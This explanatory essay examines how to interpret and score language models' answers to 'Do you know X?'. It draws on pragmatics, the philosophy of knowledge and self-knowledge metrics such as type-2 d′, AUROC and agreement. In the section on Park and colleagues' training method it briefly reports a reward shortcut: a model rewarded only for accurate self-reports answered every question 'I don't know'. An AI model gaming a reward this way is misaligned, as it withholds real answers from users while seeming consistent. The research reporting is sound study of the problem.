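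*How to Make Requests That Overcome Obstacles to Compliance* (Francik and Clark, 1985) gives more direct evidence about why speakers choose these words. It proposes that speakers look for whatever is most likely to stop the hearer from helping, and word the request to deal with it. Linglib, an online library that restates linguistic studies as computer code, summarises the paper's three experiments.

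In the main experiment, 30 people made up requests for 24 situations. In one, they wanted the time from a student who either was or clearly wasn't wearing a watch. They asked directly less often when there was a serious obstacle, and their wording tended to address that obstacle. They used "Do you know…?" when the hearer might not know, "Do you remember…?" when the hearer might have forgotten, and "Would you mind…?" when the hearer might be unwilling. Another 18 people then rated how appropriate various wordings were, from 1 to 7. "Do you know…?" averaged 5.19 when the obstacle was the hearer's ability to answer, but 2.63 when it was the hearer's willingness.

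In these ratings, "ability" includes memory and perception as well as knowledge, and the averages combine situations with large and small obstacles. So the evidence linking "Do you know…?" to doubt about knowledge is the requests people made up, not the ratings.

Even so, the speakers who chose "Do you know…?" wanted the information. Linglib gives the example "Did you happen to see what time the concert begins?", which amounts to "If you saw it, tell me." Likewise, "Do you know X?" amounts to "If you know X, tell me." The speaker means both the literal question and the request seriously, so q and r should both be high and "Yes, it's six" should be common. Clark found some tendency for one to fall as the other rose, but it was far from absolute. For "any kinds of credit cards", q was 0.67 and r was 0.85.

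An evaluator who asks "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" may really doubt that the model knows. Someone who notices that doubt has a reason to answer the literal question, but no reason to leave out the city.

### Models and the iced tea question

*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) compared people with language models on questions that invite more than a yes or no. In a typical scenario, a bar has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" The correct answer is no, but most bartenders would say more.

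In their second experiment, which had 119 participants after exclusions, Tsvilodub and colleagues put the same alternatives in different situations, so that the most useful one to mention changed. They sorted the participants' replies by what each one offered and compared them with replies from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Some replies offered other alternatives or comments.

| | Only the most useful alternative | Every alternative | No alternative |
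|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, explanation of the reasoning but no sample reply | 28% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-3, one sample question and reply | 54% | 0% | 0% |

Without help, GPT-3 tended to recite the whole list of alternatives. Showing it one sample reply stopped this, while explaining why one alternative was best made much less difference. Apparently GPT-3 could pick out the useful drink but needed an example of how much to say.

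The version of GPT-3 tested never stopped at a plain "no" in any of these conditions, but an earlier version, davinci-002, did so in up to half of its replies, depending on the prompt. How often a model stops at a bare answer can therefore vary a lot between versions.

These results are hard to apply to "Do you know X?" The questions asked whether something was available, and the true answer was always no, so the model never had a correct "yes" to add information to. The study also didn't record whether an explicit "no" came before the alternatives, so q can't be calculated. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the percentages mainly show how much a single example or a change of version can matter.

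### Why add anything to a yes or no?

*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the extra information. In its mathematical model, the hearer starts from what the asker probably wants. People who ask for iced tea usually want to drink it, so if there is none, the hearer looks for the best substitute. The study also repeated Clark's credit-card questions with 25 people, and the wording again affected how often they listed the cards.

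As Linglib sets it out, each possible reply gets a score:

(1 − β) × informativeness + β × usefulness − w × length

Informativeness is how much the reply narrows down what the bar has in stock, and usefulness is how much it helps with what the asker probably wants. The weight β sets the balance between them, and w is the penalty for each extra item. The higher a reply scores, the more often the hearer gives it.

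Linglib includes a simplified version of the bar example, with β and w both at 0.96. Mentioning the iced coffee scores about 4.3, listing all three drinks 4.0 and a plain "no" 3.2. The last two are in the wrong order, since people preferred a plain "no" to the full list. If extra words carry no penalty (w = 0), the list scores highest at 6.8, followed by the iced coffee at 5.3 and the plain "no", still at 3.2. GPT-3 also gave the full list most often when it was given no example. Tsvilodub and colleagues raise the similar possibility that effort affects people's replies more than a program's, since their participants had to type out every drink.

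The same reasoning applies when someone asks "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" The asker probably wants the city, and saying "Chicago" adds only one word to the reply. A hearer who weighed replies this way would nearly always name the city, even if unsure whether the asker meant the question as a request.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model 100 questions of the form "Do you know which city this person comes from?" and puts no limit on the reply. The model answers 2 with only "Yes", 10 with only "No", 48 with "Yes" and a city, and 40 with just a city.

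Counting every bare yes or no as an answer alone gives a = 0.12, b = 0.48 and c = 0.40, so

q = 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60

r = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

This makes it look as if the model ignored the request in a fifth of the cases where it answered the literal question. But 10 of those 12 bare answers were "No", and a model that says it doesn't know the city has no city to add. Clark analysed the restaurants that could say yes separately from those that couldn't. Doing the same here leaves 90 replies:

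q = (2 + 48) / 90 = 0.56

r = 48 / (2 + 48) = 0.96

So r was low mainly because the model sometimes said it didn't know.

The value of q is less certain. Suppose the model opens with a polite "Yes" in half of the cases where it would otherwise have skipped the literal question. In Clark's terms p is 0.5, so 0.56 = q + 0.5(1 − q), and q is about 0.11. The same 90 replies could therefore come from a model that usually takes the literal question seriously or from one that rarely does. There are now three unknowns but only two independent numbers, so more replies of the same kind wouldn't determine q.

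### From shopkeepers to models

Clark's way of sorting replies works for any respondent that answers freely, and some of his cues should also apply to language models. The difference between "Can you" and "Are you able to" is visible in the text, and a model trained on human writing has had plenty of opportunity to learn how people respond to each. The caller's purpose is harder for a model to identify. A restaurant owner knows why strangers call restaurants, but a model can infer very little from a bare trivia question about who is asking or why.

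It is also less clear what r would measure. Clark thought that many restaurant owners were unsure whether the caller wanted a list of cards, and gave one in case it helped. Developers train models to be helpful, which may lead them to add the answer whenever they have it. A high r might reflect that training rather than how the model interpreted the question. Helpfulness would be the likelier explanation if r stayed near 1 across wordings that people answered very differently, such as the questions about Master Charge and about credit cards in general.

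A shopkeeper who replies only "Nine o'clock" has in effect answered yes to the literal question. A reply that gives only the information is also weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a model, because a model can name a city without knowing the right one.

Clark's shares came from many people who each answered once. An evaluator has one model and could ask it the same question many times or many different questions. If the model always gives its most likely reply, repeating a question produces the same reply every time, so q is exactly 0 or 1 even if another reply was nearly as likely. Asking many questions avoids this, but it averages over questions that the model may have interpreted in different ways. An evaluator could also read the probabilities that the model assigns to each kind of reply, but when Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this with their older models, the probabilities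 didn't match the replies the models gave.

The formulas can't distinguish the two readings if the evaluator allows only yes or no. Every reply is then an answer alone, so the formulas give q = 1 and r = 0 for every model that follows the instruction, whether it took the question literally or as a request.

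## What would make a yes or a no true

Even if a model takes "Do you know X?" literally, the conditions for a true answer depend on what kind of phrase X is. English allows several kinds after "know".

| Form of X | Example | A yes is true if the model… |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | "Do you know that David Soul comes from Chicago?" | knows this, which requires that he does come from there |
| "whether" | "Do you know whether David Soul comes from Chicago?" | knows that he does, or knows that he doesn't |
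| "which", "who", "where" | "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" | knows the answer |
| A name | "Do you know Paris?" | is familiar with Paris, in some sense |
| A set | "Do you know all the papers on coal?" | knows every one of them |

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer (2007), in *Knowing the Answer*, observes that "knows that" and "knows whether" agree whenever the statement is true. Anyone who knows whether David Soul comes from Chicago knows that he does. The two differ when the statement is false. A model can know whether he comes from Liverpool, by knowing that he doesn't, but it can't know that he does.

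French speakers use *savoir* for knowing a fact or an answer and *connaître* for knowing a person or a place. English speakers use "know" for both, so "Do you know the capital of France?" can mean either "Do you know what the capital of France is?" or "Are you familiar with Paris?" A model has never been to Paris, so it can be familiar with the city only in a looser sense, such as recognising the name or having enough facts about the place, and the question doesn't specify how many facts are enough. "Do you know David Soul?" has the same problem.

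Questions about sets are more demanding. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recall everything they have learned on a subject and then stop. They trained small models on invented diary entries, one to eight per person, and then asked for all of one person's entries. A reply was correct only if it matched every entry exactly and added none. The smaller models tended to stop after a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones, given enough training data, usually stopped at the right number.

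These models had seen every entry, so recalling all they knew meant recalling every entry there was. But a model could list every real paper it has learned about and still be wrong to say that it knows all the papers on coal, because someone has published others. Prato and colleagues tested recall and never asked for a yes or no, so a model that passes their test might still misreport how much it knows.

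### Questions that take p for granted

Linguists call "know" *factive* because "She knows that p" can be true only if the statement p is true. Someone who says this normally *presupposes* p, or takes it for granted. The same is true of questions and negations. A speaker who asks "Do you know that the shop has closed?" or says "You don't know that the shop has closed" normally takes it for granted that the shop has closed.

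So "Do you know that p?" implies that p is true, and someone who can only answer yes or no can't separately dispute it. The table shows how an honest model would answer for one true p and one false p, depending on what it believed beforehand.

| The model's belief | "Do you know that David Soul comes from Chicago?" (true) | "Do you know that David Soul comes from Liverpool?" (false) |
|---|---|---|
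| He comes from Chicago | "Yes" | "No, he doesn't" |
| He comes from Liverpool | "No, he doesn't" | "Yes" |
| None | "No, I didn't know that" | "No, I didn't know that" |

An evaluator who sees only the first word of the answer can't tell a model that rejects p from one that has never come across it. In the Liverpool column, "no" is correct whatever the model believes, because nobody can know something false. A model that has never heard of David Soul would score as well as one that knows he came from Chicago.

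"Do you know when David Soul won the Nobel Prize?" fails in a similar way. He never won it, so there is no date to know. Schaffer gives the example of a prime number below 2, which nobody can name because none exists.

People say "No, I didn't know that" in the past tense because a listener who accepts p has just learned it, and it would be absurd to say "He comes from Chicago, but I don't know that he does." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed the same oddity in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether sentences like Moore's make sense. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than contradictions, as people do. Some seemed to be recalling the puzzle, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their written reasoning.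 A model that has learned to avoid such sentences might also avoid answering "no" to "Do you know that p?", even when p was new to it.

Models also don't reliably object when p is false. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tested models on 1,104 German questions that falsely presupposed that a politician had done something at another party's conference. GPT-4o rejected the false claim in 84% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. GPT-4o accepted the false claim for 18% of the likely-sounding events, such as speeches, but only 2% of the unlikely ones, such as karaoke. These are older models, and the factive verbs included "regret" and "resent", so the rates for "know" in a current model could be quite different.

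### Checking p instead of answering

A model can also make the opposite mistake and judge whether p is true when the question is about someone's state of mind. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (*Belief in the Machine*, 2024) gave 15 models prompts such as "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes even if p is false, since the speaker has just stated the belief. They set no correct answer for "I know that p" when p is false, because the speaker can't know something false.

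The later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models in the study were much more accurate on false beliefs held by a third person (95%) than on those held by the user (62.6%).

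Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models. Their 18 expressions did not include "I know". With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was higher for false claims.

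The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 43% of a sample of passages from it, the models mainly checked whether p was true. When p was false, they answered correctly after 25% of those passages and 76% of the rest. Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts, and accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for expressions such as "I think" and "I am certain". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. So the models could do the task, but they often answered whether p was true instead.

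These experiments concern what users believe, not what models know. The same confusion would be much harder to spot in replies to "Do you know that p?", because a model that only checked p would say yes when it judged p true and no when it judged p false, and a model reporting on its own knowledge would mostly give the same answers.

### Knowing which

Evaluators more often ask "which", "who" or "where" questions, which don't give away the answer. On the usual account, knowing the answer to such a question is knowing a fact. As Schaffer sets it out, a person knows which city David Soul comes from if and only if they know that p, where p is the true answer to "Which city does David Soul come from?" Here p is "David Soul comes from Chicago".

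Schaffer thinks the usual account leaves something out. Suppose George W. Bush is on television. "Is that Bush or Janet Jackson?" and "Is that Bush or Will Ferrell?" have the same true answer, so on the usual account anyone who knows the answer to one knows the answer to the other. But almost anyone can tell Bush from Jackson, while it may be hard to tell him from Ferrell, a comedian who impersonates him. Schaffer concludes that people know p *as the answer to a particular question*, and that the question includes the wrong answers they have to rule out.

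A defender of the usual account could say that mentioning Ferrell merely implies that the speaker can rule him out. Schaffer replies that a speaker can't cancel this supposed implicature. "I know whether it's Bush or Ferrell, but I have no evidence that it isn't Ferrell" sounds absurd.

Another defence is that someone who can't rule out Ferrell doesn't know that it's Bush, only that it isn't Jackson. Schaffer holds that "knows that" depends on the alternatives too. Someone who can tell a goldfinch from a raven but not from a canary seems right to say "I know that it's a goldfinch" when the choice is goldfinch or raven, and wrong when it is goldfinch or canary.

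Whichever side is right, an evaluator who checks a yes with a multiple-choice test has to decide which wrong answers to offer, and that decision can affect whether the yes counts as true. For example, a model might pick the right answer, Chicago, over Liverpool but not over Milwaukee.

### When some of the answers are wrong

Some questions have several true answers. Knowing one of them is enough for a true "yes" to "Do you know where I can buy an Italian newspaper?", but a true "yes" to "Do you know who passed the exam?" normally requires knowing them all. Moyer and Syrett (2018) note that the classic examples of the first kind are "where" questions, while those of the second are typically "who" questions.

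On the usual account, it makes no difference whether the person also believes some wrong answers. *Non-Reducibility with Knowledge wh* (Phillips and George, 2016) tested this with a story about Sue, whose friend tells her that two shops, Newstopia and PaperWorld, sell Italian newspapers. He is right about Newstopia, but PaperWorld sells only stationery. Participants rated their agreement with "Sue knows where she can buy an Italian newspaper" from 1 to 7. The average was 4.24, compared with 6.24 when Sue had only a true belief and 1.97 when she had only a false one.

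The extra false belief made no clear difference to "Sue knows that she can buy an Italian newspaper at Newstopia", which averaged 5.94 without it and 5.64 with it. So people could accept that Sue knew a right answer but hesitate to say that she knew where to go. Phillips and George call this false-belief sensitivity in *Knowledge wh and False Beliefs* (2018).

Perhaps people gave Sue lower ratings only because someone with a false belief is a less useful guide. To check, Phillips and George described a man who shared no language with the person looking for a newspaper. Giving him a false belief alongside his true one no longer clearly changed how useful people thought it was to hear that he knew, but the ratings of whether he knew still fell, from 6.63 to 5.21. This counts against usefulness as the explanation, though other explanations based on conversation remain possible.

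When Sue had heard about three shops, agreement also fell with each one her friend had got wrong. With two of the three wrong, it averaged 3.77, just below the midpoint. Phillips and George suggest that context sets a threshold for how many of a person's answers have to be right.

Suppose a model says it knows who was in a six-member band, then gives four right names and one wrong one. It has named 67% of the members, and 80% of the names it gave are right. An evaluator who records only whether the list is perfect treats this model the same as one that got every name wrong. Recording both percentages avoids that, but the evaluator still has to decide how high each must be for the yes to count as true.

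### What "know" can mean for a model

All of this assumes that a model can know things. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and asked 105 people about them, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief in p as high confidence in p compared with the alternatives.

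| A model knows p if… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| p is true, and the model believes p and all that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| p is true, and the model believes it with a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| p is true, and the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
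| the model believes p, and this helps it make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |
| p is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

Fierro and colleagues also asked philosophers and computer scientists whether the language models of the time knew anything. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Anyone who thinks models know nothing must count every yes to "Do you know X?" as false. An evaluator who marks some of those answers true either disagrees or is using "know" as shorthand for passing a test.

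A model can know something under one definition and not under another. Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Those claims conflict, so under the first definition in the table it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. But when Fierro and colleagues asked it to explain step by step, it gave a sound justification and noted that platypuses lack some of the usual features of mammals, so under the second definition it does know. A yes to "Do you know whether platypuses are mammals?" would therefore be false under the first definition and true under the second.

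The first definition seems too strict here. People who say mammals don't lay eggs usually mean mammals in general, and probably nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat knowledge as a matter of degree. They start with a question, some right answers and some plausible wrong ones, and use the model to give each answer a score. They then pair every right answer with every wrong one:

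K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If K is 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one.

K depends on how the answers are scored. The score can be the probability that the model would write the answer, or that it would write "True" when shown the answer. Gekhman and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether an answer is right.

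In one example, the question for Gemma 2 9B was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", counted as right, and pairing each of them with each of the four wrong answers gives eight pairs.

| Source of the scores | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
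| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of saying "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tie) | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Across about 1,700 questions and three small models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other methods. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

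It is debatable whether the model knows these answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other facts, so it couldn't have memorised the right answers. They also compared answers to the same question, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which questions were hard for the model. But when the model replies, it may not use the information the probe detects. If it said "no" when asked whether it knew such a fact, it could be right about what it can say.

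### Before calling a self-report wrong

Suppose Gemma answered "no" to "Do you know which company makes the Volvo B58?" That answer would be a mistake according to the probe's ranking, but it would probably be correct if knowing requires giving the right answer, because Gemma's most likely answer is BMW.

The right standard depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model's answers needs to know whether it can produce them. Someone worried that a model might one day reveal sensitive information, a risk Gekhman and colleagues also raise, has reason to count knowledge it doesn't normally express.

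The evaluator also has to check that the question presupposes nothing false, and decide which alternatives the model must rule out, how many answers it needs, and how many errors it may make. The evaluator should settle all this before reading the replies, because otherwise it is easy to find a standard that makes a given yes or no true.

The model may be using a different standard of knowledge from the evaluator's. Evaluators usually count any correct answer as knowledge. If the prompt doesn't include this standard, a model might answer "no" because it isn't certain and then guess "Chicago" correctly. The evaluator would record a mistake, although the "no" was true by a standard that requires certainty.

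## Separating knowledge from self-knowledge in the scores

Once an evaluator decides what counts as knowing an answer, each reply to "Do you know X?" is right or wrong. Many evaluators still report only the *yes-rate*, the share of self-report questions the model answers with yes. A model can have a high yes-rate for reasons other than knowing a lot.

### What goes into a yes-rate

Let a be the model's accuracy, the share of direct questions it answers correctly. The *hit rate*, H, is how often the model says yes to questions it answers correctly. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is how often it says yes to questions it answers wrongly. Then

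yes-rate = aH + (1 − a)F

Very different models can have the same yes-rate. Suppose three models each say yes to 60 questions out of 100. The first answers exactly those 60 correctly. The second answers only 20 of the 100 correctly, and its yeses don't depend on whether it can answer the question. The third answers 90 correctly but is cautious, and says yes to only 60 of those. The yes-rate therefore mixes knowledge, self-knowledge and readiness to say yes.

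The yes-rate equals accuracy only if the model gives as many false yeses as false noes. A model with perfect self-knowledge gives neither, but the rates can also match when a model makes many errors of both kinds. Park and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 3B, to report on its knowledge. Afterwards it answered 51.2% of trivia questions correctly and said yes to 51.4%. It gave a false yes to about 15 questions in 100 and a false no to another 15, so the two rates nearly matched even though the model misjudged its own knowledge on about 30% of the questions.

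Models can differ far more in how readily they say yes than in what they can do. In Xia and colleagues' tests of fourteen models on words the models failed to name, reports of having a word on the tip of the tongue ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B. The number of words that a model failed to name but could recognise varied only about fourfold.

### Sensitivity

To measure self-knowledge, an evaluator needs a number that shows how well yes and no separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how readily the model says yes in general. Park and colleagues use one from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell two things apart, such as a faint sound and silence.

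The theory treats the model as if it had some degree of confidence about each question and said yes whenever that confidence passed a threshold. Confidence on the questions it gets right forms one bell curve, and confidence on those it gets wrong forms another. A low threshold produces more yeses of both kinds. Self-knowledge is the distance between the curves, which stays the same wherever the threshold lies:

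d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. So a model that says yes to 84% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1. A model that says yes less often, with rates of 50% and 16%, has the same d′.

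The full name is *type-2 d′*, because the measure concerns judgements about the model's own answers. A d′ of 0 means the model says yes equally often whether or not it can answer. Park and colleagues describe 0.5 as low, 1 as moderate, and 2.5 or more as close to perfect.

They tested eight models on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. For GPT 5.2, they report an accuracy of 85.24% and a yes-rate of 92.59%, and 12.25% of its yeses went to questions that it answered wrongly. Its d′ follows from these three figures:

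1. It said yes and was right on 92.59% × 87.75% = 81.25% of all questions.
2. It answered 85.24% correctly, so H = 81.25 / 85.24 = 0.953.
3. It said yes and was wrong on 92.59% × 12.25% = 11.34% of all questions.
4. It answered 14.76% wrongly, so F = 11.34 / 14.76 = 0.768.
5. d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.953) − Φ⁻¹(0.768) = 1.676 − 0.734 = 0.94.

So GPT 5.2 said yes to about 95% of the questions it could answer, but also to 77% of those it couldn't. The table gives the results for all eight models, with hit and false-alarm rates calculated in the same way. The last column shows d′ after the training that Park and colleagues gave the open models.

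| Model | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d′ after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 | |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 | |
| Llama3.2 3B | 53.7% | 14.6% | 17% | 12% | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 36.2% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma3 4B | 46.5% | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 0.04 | 0.92 |
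| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 53.8% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 18.2% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 | 1.02 |

Claude said yes least often of the three commercial models, despite having the highest accuracy. Its d′ was level with GPT 5.2's and well above Gemini's. Its low yes-rate therefore reflects a higher threshold for saying yes, rather than less knowledge or worse self-knowledge. With the same d′ and GPT's threshold, Claude would have said yes about 94% of the time. The prompt told models to say yes only if they were sure, and Claude may have applied that instruction more strictly.

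Gemma3 4B is the extreme case among the open models. It responded yes for 20% of the questions it could answer and 19% of those it couldn't, so a yes gave almost no indication of whether it could answer a question.

### Using degrees of confidence

A yes or no hides how close the decision was. Before a model writes its reply, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an evaluator with access to those probabilities can calculate a graded score:

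D = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The evaluator can then plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold for D, which gives a *ROC curve*. The area under the curve, or *AUROC*, summarises all the thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher D than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Gekhman and colleagues' K also counts correctly ordered pairs, but its pairs are different answers to one question rather than different questions.

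The graded score, which uses the probabilities behind the yes-no replies, can separate right from wrong better than the replies do. Before training, Qwen2.5 1.5B had a d′ of 0.20, which would normally go with an AUROC of about 0.56, but its AUROC was 0.67.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, distinguishes this from *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. A model that reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong may be badly calibrated overall, but a user can pick out its mistakes.

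Cacioli measured the confidence of four small open models by the probability each gave to the words of its own answer. On TriviaQA, the least accurate model, Llama-3-8B-Base, had the highest AUROC (0.847), and the most accurate, Gemma-2-9B, had the lowest (0.760). Cacioli also measured how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. The models' ranking on this measure was nearly the reverse of their accuracy ranking on TriviaQA, but the two rankings were unrelated on a second set of questions.

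OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the commercial models in the table. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives more recent figures, using confidence ratings instead of yes-no answers. On 108 multiple-choice trials, the AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5's figure depends on only six wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had no AUROC because it gave no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

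### Teaching facts and teaching self-report

Comparing models doesn't show whether knowledge and self-knowledge can change separately within a single model. Park and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the question-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events.

| Stage | Accuracy on the invented facts | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.45% | 0.23 |
| After learning the facts | 51.64% | 0.20 |
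| After training in self-report | 51.09% | 0.65 |

Learning the facts raised accuracy by 50 percentage points but left d′ about the same. The model had learned many of the answers but could barely tell which ones. The figures that Park and colleagues report imply that its yes-rate rose from about 23% to at least 45%, and its false-alarm rate from about 23% to at least 41%. An evaluator who counted yeses might have noticed that the model had learned something, but would have had little idea which facts it had learned.

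The starting d′ of 0.23 is uncertain because the model had almost no knowledge to report before training. Its few correct answers were accidental matches with common words.

For the last stage, Park and colleagues used a method they call Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), with ordinary trivia questions instead of the invented ones. It works like this:

1. Make 32 copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights.
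2. Put 256 direct questions and the matching self-report questions to every copy.
3. Give a copy one point for each correct direct answer and one for each yes or no that matches whether its answer was correct.
4. Shift the original model's weights towards the changes in the copies that scored well, and repeat 750 times.

The point for correct answers prevents a shortcut that the model learned when Park and colleagues rewarded only matching. It answered every direct question with "I don't know", so it could easily and truthfully say "no" when asked whether it knew the answer. Rewarding only correct answers hardly improved self-knowledge. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 42.9% to 44.2%, and d′ from 0.20 to 0.24.

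The rise to 0.65 on the invented facts is weak evidence that the model had learned to report on new knowledge. After the training, the model's yes or no matched its correctness on 48.97% of the questions, and saying no to everything would have matched on 48.91%. Together with the accuracy and the d′, this would mean that the model said yes to fewer than one question in a thousand, so the 0.65 would depend on a few replies.

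The results on ordinary trivia are firmer. The same training raised the 1.5B model's d′ there from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 42.9% to 41.9%, and it still answered yes to 38% of the questions. The 3B model's d′ rose even higher, but its accuracy also rose by about 15 points, so it is a less clear example of self-knowledge improving on its own.

### The "I don't know" check

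A model might learn to answer one form of self-report question without getting better at reporting what it knows. To check for this, Park and colleagues used a single prompt that asked the direct question and allowed the reply "I don't know". They counted "I don't know" as a no and anything else as a yes. None of the models had seen this format during training.

The strictest measure was how often the model's yes-or-no answers to the self-report question and in the new format both matched whether its ordinary direct answer was correct.

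| Model | Before training | After training | Best constant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5% | 45.9% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.9% | 59.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.9% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

The last column shows the calculated score each trained model would have got by always claiming to know, or always claiming not to, in both formats. All three models became much more consistent across formats, which suggests they had not just learned to handle one prompt. But only the 3B model beat that score, so consistency is a poor guide to how much self-knowledge the other two had.

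### Why agreement misleads

Agreement between a model's yes or no and its correctness is easy to calculate:

agreement = aH + (1 − a)(1 − F)

A model that always says yes scores a, and one that always says no scores 1 − a. On the trivia questions, which were easy for the three commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement (90.7%) but the lowest d′, while Claude had the lowest agreement (81.9%) but the highest d′. Either would have scored about 93% by always saying yes.

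On hard questions, agreement favors a model that keeps saying no. On a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, Qwen2.5 3B got only 11.9% right before training in self-report, and its agreement was 82.8%. After the training, its d′ rose from 0.34 to 0.84, but its agreement fell to 62.4%.

Agreement can even rise while self-knowledge disappears. Park and colleagues tried R-Tuning, an existing method that teaches a model to answer only the questions it seems to know the answer to and to decline the rest. Agreement rose from 60.4% to 78.5%, but accuracy dropped to 21.2%, so always saying no would have scored 78.8%. The model's d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning it was now slightly more likely to say yes when it was wrong than when it was right. R-Tuning did achieve the different goal it was designed for, which was better decisions about when to refuse.

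The knowledge-boundary test in AwarenessBench, which Li and colleagues presented in July 2026, uses agreement on very hard questions. Its 453 questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions in many fields. The model answers a question, then sees it again in a separate conversation and says yes or no when asked if it can solve it. Li and colleagues repeat this five times per question.

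Suppose a model gets 20% of these questions right. If it answers no every time, it scores 80. Another model with the same accuracy answers yes for 80% of the questions it gets right and half of those it gets wrong. Its d′ is 0.84, about as much self-knowledge as the better commercial models showed on trivia, but it scores only 56. Ranking the two models by d′ would reverse their order.

Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2 for the test, which makes the scores look better than they are. A model that tossed a coin for each yes or no would score about 50, however many of the questions it could answer. A score of 40 would therefore be below chance, even though it is about twice the listed baseline.

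The 18 models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, scored between 23.6 (Claude 3 Haiku) and 65.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off) on the knowledge-boundary test, and 13 of them scored below 50. A low score could come from saying yes too readily, from poor self-knowledge or from both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

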